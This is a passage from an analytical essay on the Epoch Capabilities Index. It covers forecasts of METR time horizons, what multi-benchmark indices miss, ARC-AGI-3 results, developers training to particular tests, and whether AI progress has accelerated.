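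On a set of 45 models and 16 tasks, combining this map with a method like BenchPress reduced the average error on missing scores from 9.6 points to 6.9, or by 28%. On another set of 93 models and 18 tasks, the error fell only from 10.5 points to 10.0. The map helped more when few scores were available. With ten models and 20% of the tasks observed, it reduced the error on the second set from 20.8 points to 17.1. (These are mean errors, which large misses affect more, so they aren't comparable with the medians from BenchPress.)

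Testing a model directly on even a few questions can also help predict its scores. On the 45-model set, combining a model's answer to one question per task with other models' answers gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 8.1 for scoring the model on eight questions per task. For someone who can run any test on a new model, this is probably a better use of time than refining a forecast from other benchmarks.

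*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) argues for first running the benchmarks that best predict all the others. One standard method from information theory instead favours tests that the chosen set predicts poorly, so it can select an odd test that predicts nothing else. Across eleven tables of public scores, Smola's criterion gave the best predictions for held-out models wherever there was enough data to estimate the correlations. Odd tests may still be worth running, because nobody can infer their scores from the other tests.

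All three approaches predict scores on benchmarks that some models have already taken. None of them can predict how a model will do on a benchmark that doesn't exist yet, or on work that no benchmark covers.

### From the ECI to METR's time horizon

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability estimates, the basis of the ECI, could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using a random sample of about 60% of the models with a measured horizon, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85).

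Even with an R² of 0.85, a single prediction can have a sizeable error. If horizons typically vary by a factor of four (two doublings) around their average, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.77 doublings, so the prediction for one model would often be off by a factor of 1.7.

They then repeated the exercise with one benchmark at a time:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Capability estimate from all benchmarks | 0.85 |
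| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |

The other 20 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data. FrontierMath predicted best, but it had only about ten models, which left roughly four for the check. Six benchmarks beat the combined estimate, each with at most 13 models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so predicting the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. That benchmark tests software skills, as METR's tasks mostly do, so its failure probably has more to do with the small number of models than with the skills it measures. The combined estimate's lead over GPQA Diamond is also uncertain, because it had only about twice as many models as the largest of the six benchmarks that beat it.

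The random split makes the test easier than a real forecast, because the fitted and hidden models come from the same years. Capability and time horizon have both risen steadily, so release date alone might predict horizons well on such a split. A stricter test would fit the line to older models and check whether capability predicts the time horizons of newer ones better than release date does.

The fitted conversion, with the horizon in minutes, is

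horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where *C* is capability on the 2025 scale. The table compares the results with METR's measurements in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which came out after the conversion. (METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.)

| AI model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
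| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours |

These examples show what a typical error looks like, but they are not tests on unseen models, since METR had published earlier horizons for them. The formula's largest error is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the direction one would expect from the Claude models' strength in software.

### Four months or five?

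Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. In the main text, they write that this corresponds to a doubling time of about 5 months for the time horizon, but in a footnote they give about 4. The formula gives 4.1 months, since the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, in a year, which is 2.9 doublings. The interval for the capability trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months, so 5 months is possible but at the slow end.

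The usual ECI scale gives a similar answer. One doubling takes 0.188 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, which Epoch AI rounded to 5 when the index launched. At 13 ECI points a year, the same growth rate as 0.55 units a year, the rounded figure gives a doubling time of 4.6 months. Epoch also warns that other quantities may not rise linearly with the ECI, so a doubling may not take 5 points at higher levels.

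### The forecast for 2028 and the measurements so far

Extending the trend by three years, Ho and colleagues forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula for converting capability to time horizon reproduces the interval but not the 17 weeks. Starting from GPT-5's 2.65 and adding three years of growth at the two ends of the growth interval gives capabilities of 4.00 and 4.66. The formula converts these to 440 and 5,020 hours, or 2.6 and 30 weeks of 168 hours each. The central growth rate gives a capability of 4.30 and a horizon of 1,330 hours, or 8 weeks, and even a capability of 4.4 gives only 11 weeks.

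Using 168-hour weeks also makes the forecast look more modest than it is, because METR's horizons refer to people's working time. In 40-hour weeks, the central forecast is 33 weeks of skilled work, with an interval of 11 to 125. That interval includes only the uncertainty in the capability trend, not the uncertainty in the conversion, which is hard to justify for a horizon more than 400 times as long as GPT-5's.

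The first months of the forecast can already be compared with measurements. The forecast starts from GPT-5's three-hour horizon in August 2025 and doubles it every 4.1 months, which gives about 8 hours in February 2026 and 12 hours in April. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which selected companies received in April. Both measurements are above the forecast, though part of the gap may come from METR's new task set, which also lengthened GPT-5's horizon. The rough agreement is encouraging, but it covers only the first eight months of a three-year forecast.

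Agreement at higher levels is hard to check. The best model on the index has an ECI of 173, which the formula converts to a time horizon of about 107 hours. In May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. The conversion may still hold at 100 hours, or it may become inaccurate somewhere above 16.

Future comparisons will also be less independent, because METR's horizons now feed into the index. The effect is probably small for a model with dozens of scores, but it could matter for a new leading model with only a few. A clean test would require calculating the index without METR's data.

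### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. They fitted a straight line to frontier capability up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, one that uses more computation to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, and the researchers chose this cut-off because it was the hardest for their method.

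A small error in forecasting capability can produce a large error in the predicted time horizon. If the capability forecast is 0.2 units too low, the predicted horizon is too short by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.2), or 2.1. For scale, 0.2 units is about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The test is useful because it extrapolates through time, unlike the random split for the time horizons. However, it is only one forecast over one year. New scores also change the estimates for older models, so a strict version would have to remove every score and benchmark that appeared after September 2024 and refit the index.

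The forecast missed because training methods changed, and nothing in the earlier scores pointed to that change. The correlation between skills could not have helped either, since reasoning models raised scores on many benchmarks at about the same time. A forecaster who had used the trend in mathematics to predict science, or the reverse, would have predicted too low in either case.

### From test scores to useful work

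The links so far all connect test scores to other test results. They differ in what the researchers held back:

| Link | Results held back |
|---|---|
| Components to "emergent" tasks (Ruan and colleagues) | 30 larger models, then 20 newer ones |
| Components to agent tests (Ruan and colleagues) | The top one or two models |
| Factors to a missing subtask (Kearns) | The top 20% of scores |
| Known to missing scores (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | Half of each model's scores, then 27 newer models |
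| Answers to missing scores (Helm and colleagues) | Scores removed at random |
| Capability to time horizon (Ho and colleagues) | 40% of models, chosen at random |
| Past to future capability (Ho and colleagues) | The year after September 2024 |

As for useful work, AI Futures, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, assumes a link between the ECI and revenue. This assumption may be reasonable in a forecast that has to put some number on AI's economic effects, but it isn't evidence that the link exists.

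Fitting AI companies' past revenue to the ECI would not show whether capability affects revenue. Both have risen, so they would correlate even if customers paid no attention to capability, like Yule's church weddings and death rates. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how fast companies adopt new software. A better test would compare developers to see whether those whose models gained more on the index than expected also gained more revenue afterwards.

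Software developers' activity can rise much more than their output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of producing a release. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time, while deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the other 64%. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or 77% of the original time. Developers can then produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, releases could rise by only 56%. In this example, better coding scores would bring smaller and smaller gains in output until AI also sped up the other steps. (The 180%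 is an upper figure, so the true shares may be quite different.)

The study measures what happens when developers use AI tools. It doesn't test whether models with higher benchmark scores lead to more releases. Researchers could test that only by comparing the output of similar developers working on similar projects with models of different capability.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring paid work. AI systems attempt the kinds of projects that clients pay freelancers to do, and people judge whether the results would be acceptable. A system that does most of a project well can still fail it by making one serious mistake, as a freelancer might, so the test is stricter than a benchmark that gives credit for each correct step.

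Epoch AI includes the Remote Labor Index in the ECI, along with GDPval and other tests based on professional tasks. This makes the ECI somewhat more relevant to work, but its correlation with the Remote Labor Index is no longer an independent check. These tests have little weight in the ECI while models score very low on them. A benchmark with an expected score of 3% has about a ninth of the weight of one with an expected score of 50%, if the two are otherwise alike.

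Zhu found that GDPval correlates with academic tests almost as strongly as with other work-like tests, which suggests that general capability would predict some of these results. One could measure how much by removing all the work-based benchmarks from the index, fitting it to models released before a certain date, and predicting how later models do on the Remote Labor Index. Even a good result would apply only to projects that a client can specify in advance and hand to someone outside the company.

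## What does an index of many tests leave out?

An index like the ECI can predict other test results fairly well and still miss things that matter to a forecaster. A large gain in one skill may hardly change the overall score, and the index can't measure a skill that none of its tests require. The ECI also orders tasks by how hard they are for models, which can differ a lot from how hard they are for people. The score also depends on which tests people build and which ones developers prepare for.

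### A leap on three tests out of 60

Suppose an index has 60 equally informative benchmarks, and on only three of them a new model performs like one 20 ECI points higher, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, that could mean a rise from 50% to 95%. The model's ECI would go up by 3 × 20 / 60, or 1 point. Epoch AI reports 90% intervals of about 3 points either side for recent frontier models (158.9 to 164.7 for Claude Opus 5, for example), so a 1-point gain would be hard to tell from noise. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain would look like less than four weeks of ordinary progress.

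The effect can be larger in practice, because real benchmarks aren't equally informative. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch's public code to plot how precisely a score on each benchmark determines a model's ECI, and the precision depends on the model's level. A leading model has saturated many of the older tests. If its expected score is about 98% on 40 of the 60 benchmarks and about 50% on the rest, each saturated test has about 8% of the weight of an unsaturated one. The same leap on three unsaturated tests then raises the ECI by 2.6 points. Most models also have scores on only some of the tests. For a model with 15 equally informative scores, the leap raises the ECI by 4 points, which creates the opposite problem of making a narrow gain look like a general one.

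Epoch AI says in its FAQ that highly specialised models may get low ECI values despite being very capable in their own domain. A narrow leap would still be visible in the individual test scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points around an expected 50%, a score of 95% is 4.5 standard deviations above expectation, and three such scores would be hard to overlook. A forecaster who checks the residuals, or a domain index such as the Cyber ECI, would notice the leap, but one who follows only the overall ECI could easily miss it.

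### Skills that the tests don't probe

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tries to calculate how much a set of benchmarks can miss. The calculation starts with the "effective dimensionality" of a table of scores, which is the square of the number of benchmarks divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It ranges from 1, if every benchmark ranks models identically, to the number of benchmarks, if they are all unrelated. The three benchmarks in the earlier example, which correlate at 0.7, had eigenvalues of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so their effective dimensionality is 9 / 5.94, or about 1.5.

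| Scores | Benchmarks | All models | Top half of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Extended set (v1 and v2) | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Epoch AI's database | 31 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

The first three figures are higher among the top half of models, probably because of restriction of range, since models close in general capability differ mainly in other ways. The LiveBench figure for top models is weak evidence because it comes from only 19 models. In a sample that small, seven unrelated tests would have an effective dimensionality of a little over 5, because some would correlate by chance.

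Wang then derives a bound on how different two models can be when their scores are the same. Similarly, two solid objects can have the same width at every angle measured and still differ in between. Halving the gaps between angles takes twice as many angles in two dimensions, four times as many in three, and 16 times as many in five. If benchmarks work like these widths, a few more tests won't reduce the possible difference much. In any direction that no benchmark measures, the two models can differ by as much as the range of possible capabilities allows.

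Much of this argument depends on treating a model's capabilities as a solid shape. If each model instead has five abilities, and each benchmark score is a weighted sum of them, then five sufficiently different benchmarks determine all five abilities, apart from noise, because there are five equations and five unknowns. Wang correctly argues that assuming a convex shape (one without dents) is conservative, because more complicated shapes could hide even more. But a short list of abilities is simpler than a convex shape, and would leave no gaps between the angles.

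The numbers in the paper also don't support its conclusion. For the top half of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Wang calculates that two models with the same scores could be as much as 21.2 units apart. But all the models lie within a radius of 5.05 units, so no two can be more than 10.1 apart, and the bound rules nothing out. The same is true of the other two leaderboards for which Wang calculates a bound. The calculation also uses an angle that can't exceed 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, under the paper's own formula, yet the listed values run from 1.88 to 2.10.

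A simpler experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks of the extended set in half 500 times and compared how the two halves ranked 148 models. In 92% of the splits, the two halves ranked different models first, and on average 2.83 of the top five differed. About two models were in both top fives, compared with fewer than 0.2 if the rankings had been unrelated. So a different set of tests will probably put another model first, but usually one that was already near the top.

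The coverage argument still applies to dimensions of ability that no benchmark tests, and nobody can measure their extent from the scores. If benchmarks sample abilities at random, the share of the variation in ability that they capture should be about the effective dimensionality divided by the true number of dimensions. Wang's estimates of the true number range from 6 to 184. With an effective dimensionality of 4.8, the 12 benchmarks could therefore capture anywhere from 3% to 80% of the variation.

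The ADeLe Team, who promote a rival method of evaluation, point out that statistics based on differences between models, such as factor analysis, can't find an ability that all the models in a sample have or all lack, because it causes no differences in their scores. Benchmark names also don't show what an index covers. The team compared what 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with what their questions require. On the team's scale, where a higher percentage means a closer match, no benchmark exceeded 40% and nine scored 0%.

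Their alternative is to define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each ability a question requires. A model's profile comes from how well it does at each level of difficulty on those ratings, so it doesn't depend on other models' results. They used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models would get right on unfamiliar tasks. When a question the model got right was paired with one it got wrong, the method gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success in 73% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. This is useful evidence that models have more than one ability. However, none of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and a fixed list of 18 abilities can also leave something out.

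The practical way to widen an index's coverage is to keep adding unusual tests. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These aims can conflict, since a test of a neglected skill is unlikely to be widely used at first.

### Adding people to the index

A difficulty of 170 on the ECI scale means that today's models find a benchmark hard. It doesn't mean that people do. The four-axis version of the index tries to include both by treating nine human "tiers" as test-takers, ranging from average people to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities (θ), and each benchmark has four weights (*a*), a difficulty (*d*) and a score from guessing (*g*):

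expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The table shows where the best models stood at the end of August 2026, according to six of the ten runs of the analysis.

| Axis | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Probably above average people, below experts | Match domain experts by spring 2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every tier | Already passed |
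| Agentic capabilities | About level with skilled generalists | Pass expert committees by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Below people | None |

The names of the axes suggest broader abilities than the tests measure. On the science axis, every model since 2023 scores above every human tier, although no one would have preferred a 2023 model to a committee of scientists. The tests reward knowing facts from a whole field, and even specialists know only part of their field. The human lead on the fourth axis is equally misleading, because current models have no scores on the tests that best define it.

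The other four runs explained the scores equally well but placed people differently. On fluid intelligence, they put the best models still below average people. On agentic capabilities, they put the human tiers 2.7 units lower on average, so models would soon pass all of them. The two groups of runs agree about the best models' abilities but not about people's. Ordinary people have mostly taken tests that people find easy, and experts have mostly taken hard ones, so there are few direct comparisons between the tiers. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Better data on people would probably help more than adding a fifth axis.

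### Tests that people pass and models fail

Haznitrama and colleagues found direct evidence that models and people find different things hard. They used a memory game in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens without revisiting empty ones. People scored 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even with the full record. Across versions of the tests, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse where people did worse. The other eight showed no such pattern or the reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models, so more capable models may be becoming more like people in this respect, though only 11 people took part.

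A better-known example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. People solved all 135 games, while the best model at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

These percentages exaggerate the gap. For each level, the score is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finished every level with twice the human figure would score 25%, and a person who needed 1.5 times as many actions would score 44%. A model could score 7.8% by solving every level with 3.6 times the human figure, though Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, takes that score to mean that the model solves fewer than one game in ten.

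The scores have risen quickly since then:

| System | Reported in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | Official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Official |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 38.3% | OpenAI's own |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Official |
| Tufa Labs (competition entry) | December | 72.56% | Competition |
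| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 100% | Provider adapter |

The September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Models no longer fail this test, although the 100% result required a special set-up and so isn't directly comparable with the official scores.

Part of the original gap came from the way ARC Prize ran the test. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and the tester reports them. The true effect may be smaller than it looks, because the two scores may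 not cover the same games. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain in its title.

The ECI gave little sign of this progress. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 at 158.7, GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6. Their official ARC-AGI-3 scores were 0.43%, 7.8% and 30.2%. Between the first two models, the ECI rose by 2.4 points and the ARC-AGI-3 score rose 18-fold. The slope is about 1.2, nearly six times the slope for the original ARC-AGI. A forecaster could have known from the ECI that models were improving, but not that they were about to get much better at this kind of task.

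### Which tests people build, report and train for

If developers report only their best results, an index that relies on them will be too high. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the best four, which is enough to qualify for the ECI if the scores aren't too extreme. If the capability implied by each benchmark varies around the model's true level with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best four will overstate that level by 2.7 points on average. Adding eight scores from independent evaluators would reduce the error to 0.9 points. Epoch AI relies on such scores to limit the effect of cherry-picking.

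The remaining bias probably affects older models most, because the developer-reported benchmarks in the index are mostly older tests. If so, the index overestimates the older models' capabilities and slightly underestimates progress since then.

Independent testing can't correct for a developer that trains a model to do well on a particular test. The evaluator measures the score accurately, but the score no longer shows how the model would do on other tasks. Epoch concedes that it may overestimate some models' capabilities as a result. Training on the test task can raise scores even if no questions have leaked.

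Claude Opus 5 may be an example. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributes its lead on that benchmark to stronger reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, though one private benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

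Developers can also tailor the software they build around a model to a particular test. The Decoder reports that in an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted set-up and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Private tests and tests written after a model's release partly protect against both problems, but they are costly to maintain, and a new test starts with too few scores to affect an index much.

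### Does safety rise with capability?

Some properties that matter for safety rise with general capability, so a forecaster can expect more of them as the ECI goes up. One is knowledge that could help someone make weapons, which the WMDP test measures. WMDP's chemistry and biology sections, along with GPQA and FrontierMath, are among the tests that best define the science axis in the four-axis index. The best models score 81% on chemistry and 88% on biology, compared with 43% and 61% for experts in those fields. Models that improve at science in general will tend to know more of this material, though knowing the answers isn't the same as being able to guide someone through making a weapon. Models' ability to attack computer systems has also grown, at times faster than its earlier trend.

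Whether a model refuses harmful requests, however, depends largely on how its developer trains it to respond. A developer can make a capable model strict or permissive, so a model's ECI is a poor guide to how strict it will be. As described earlier, strictness helps on some safety benchmarks and hurts on others.

Truthfulness seems to fall somewhere in between. TruthfulQA grouped with reasoning tests in one study and with a test of refusals in another. Of the 12 benchmarks in Wang's extended set, it was the one that the five largest components explained least well, though they still accounted for 77% of its variance. (TruthfulQA is itself one of the 12, which raises that figure.)

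When a new model does better on a safety benchmark, the gain may reflect general capability rather than work on safety. One check is to compare the model with others at the same ECI. Suppose models typically gain 5 points on a truthfulness test as their ECI rises from 150 to 160. A new model at 160 that beats an older one at 150 by 5 points has only kept pace, while a gain of 12 points would suggest that the developer did something beyond improving general capability. The same comparison on a test of refusals would show whether safeguards are improving as models learn more about dangerous subjects, which we can't learn from the ECI alone.

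## Can an index of many tests show that progress as a whole is speeding up?

A large gain on a few tests can be invisible in an index of sixty, but a change of pace across most skills should show up. Epoch AI measures the pace using record-setting models, those that scored higher on the ECI than all earlier models of their kind. The table gives selected values from the 1 September 2026 data and separates reasoning models from the others.

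| Model | Released | Kind | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Non-reasoning | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Non-reasoning | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
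| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Reasoning | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Reasoning | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The frontier rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, and then by 36 points in the next 27 months. The first figure is uncertain because GPT-4's own value is uncertain. If that value was really 121, the frontier rose by more than 5 points in the first year. GPT-4 was also far ahead of its rivals, so the slow first year partly reflects how long it took anyone to beat it.

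### One bend or two separate lines

To measure the change of pace, Ho and colleagues at Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, and estimated the date of the bend from the data. The bend was in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 capability units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. On the ECI scale, those slopes are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the same date and a speed-up of 90%.

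The September 2026 analysis instead fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others gained 6. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, along with seven named earlier models.

Fitting a trend line with a single bend assumes that progress is continuous and changed pace once, so the line cannot show a sudden jump. Fitting separate lines for reasoning models and other models allows a jump, but it assumes that the kind of model is what matters and that each kind improves at a constant rate. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, which is almost nine months of progress at the slower pace.

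If that jump was real, the single bend puts the change too early, because a line that can't jump has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time. So the April date doesn't mean that anything happened in April. When extended backwards, Epoch's two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models.

However, the non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up. Their record rose by 0.3 points in the year to Claude 3 Opus and by 11 points in the following year, to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines these two years, and 14 points a year is only a modest increase over the faster one. Reasoning models therefore probably don't explain the whole speedup, unless the flat year comes from an error in GPT-4's value.

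### How often does the method raise a false alarm?

Ho and colleagues simulated a speed-up to find out how quickly an index could be used to detect it. They created artificial models whose capability rises at a steady rate until a chosen date and twice as fast afterward, and benchmarks that get harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy scores for the models on these benchmarks and estimated capability from the scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

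With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, even when progress became eight times as fast.

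The method also detected accelerations in simulations where progress had a constant pace. It did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. One likely reason is that the method chooses the bend date that fits best. With only a handful of frontier models a year, progress often looks faster after some date by chance.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in pace. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm should raise that estimate to only about 40% with a false alarm rate of 38%, or to 64% with the lowest rate, 14%. Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

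The ratio in the real data was 1.95, just below the detection rule's threshold of 2, but the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty. The 2024 speed-up has lasted longer than the few months the simulations allow for detection, which is stronger evidence for it than the ratio is.

### Which other measures sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This is a stricter test than checking which curve fits best, because a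 flexible curve can always follow past data closely.

The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose roughly two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line described it best.

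The three measures that agree overlap. The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks that are also used in the mathematics index, and it now includes METR's horizons. All three lean towards mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that tasks that are not checked automatically may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML V2 also tests programming, but its trend has been steady. One possible reason is that it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions under which developers have mostly been training their models. If so, the speed-up depends on working conditions as well as on the subject. The evidence is thin, though, because only about a year of WeirdML V2 data comes from before reasoning models.

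Even where progress clearly sped up, estimates of how much vary. Epoch AI puts the acceleration in METR's time horizon at 40%, starting in October 2024, while Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, an acceleration of 75%. Several curves that bend upwards continuously also predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The data therefore don't show whether progress moved once to a faster, constant pace or keeps getting faster. For a forecast two or three years ahead, this matters more than whether the 2024 change was 40% or 90%.

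### Could the scale itself produce the bend?

The ECI ranks models, but the distances between their scores depend on assumptions. The table shows the same steady improvement on three scales. All three scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rank all the models in the same order.

| Year | Original scale | Stretched at the top | Compressed at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
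| 1 | 144 | 142.9 | 145.0 |
| 2 | 158 | 161.3 | 155.6 |
| 3 | 172 | 187.3 | 163.0 |

If *x* is the number of points above 130 on the original scale, the stretched scale is

130 + 20 × (e^(x/40) − 1) / (e^0.5 − 1)

and the compressed one is

130 + 20 × (1 − e^(−x/40)) / (1 − e^(−0.5))

Progress is a constant 14 points a year on the original scale. On the stretched scale, the yearly gains for the same models are 12.9, 18.3 and 26.0 points, so progress appears to double in pace. On the compressed scale, their yearly gains fall from 15.0 to 7.4 points.

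Benchmark scores can only partly rule out such a rescaling, because each benchmark has its own slope. Stretching the scale by 50% around a benchmark's difficulty and lowering that benchmark's slope by a third leaves its expected scores almost unchanged.

This works best for steep benchmarks, which cover a short part of the scale. The stretched scale expands by a factor of only 1.4 over the 13 points in which ARC-AGI goes from 20% to 80%. Over WeirdML's 35 points, the factor is 2.4, which would make the curve visibly lopsided. Benchmarks with shallow slopes therefore constrain the scale most. Apart from that constraint, the spacing depends on the assumption that new, hard benchmarks tend to be about as steep as old, easy ones. Epoch's Bayesian version makes this assumption in its prior for slopes.

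In *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on it. Epoch says that the number of points gained per year means nothing by itself, but that a change in that number does indicate faster or slower progress.

This is right if only the size of the unit is arbitrary. Doubling every value would double both slopes and leave their ratio at 1.95. A sudden bend also remains after any smooth stretching of the scale, because models released just before and just after it are at almost the same place on the scale, so both slopes change by the same factor. But the reply doesn't hold for a ratio between averages over several years. On the stretched scale, progress is twice as fast in the third year as in the first, even though there is no bend. An abrupt change is therefore more believable than a gradual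 one.

The scale could explain all of the difference between 14 and 6 points a year only if a point among reasoning models represented less than half as much progress as a point among the others. That is possible, but it would be a large distortion over a fairly short range. Growth in METR's horizons, which are measured in people's working time, also sped up. This offers some independent support, although plotting the horizons on a logarithmic scale is also a choice.

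### New benchmarks and refits

New benchmarks can make progress appear to change pace at the top of the scale, where there is the least data. Suppose one model scores 30% on a new test and its successor scores 60%, a gap of 1.25 in log-odds. If the test's slope is 0.15, the successor is 8.4 points more capable, but if the slope is 0.10, it is 12.5 points more capable. That 4.1-point difference equals more than three months of progress at 14 points a year. If the newest tests all receive slopes that are too shallow, progress seems to speed up just as they enter the index, and if the slopes are too steep, it seems to slow down.

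Refitting the index also changes the scores of older models. Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 153.99 in the data for Epoch AI's earlier analysis and 153.06 in September 2026. A shift of one point makes little difference to the pace measured over three years, but it could noticeably change the pace measured over a few months.

Several of these problems affect the latest record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The September trend predicts 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of about 164.5 to 174 for the next record-setting model, so the score is at the upper edge of the range expected from steady progress.

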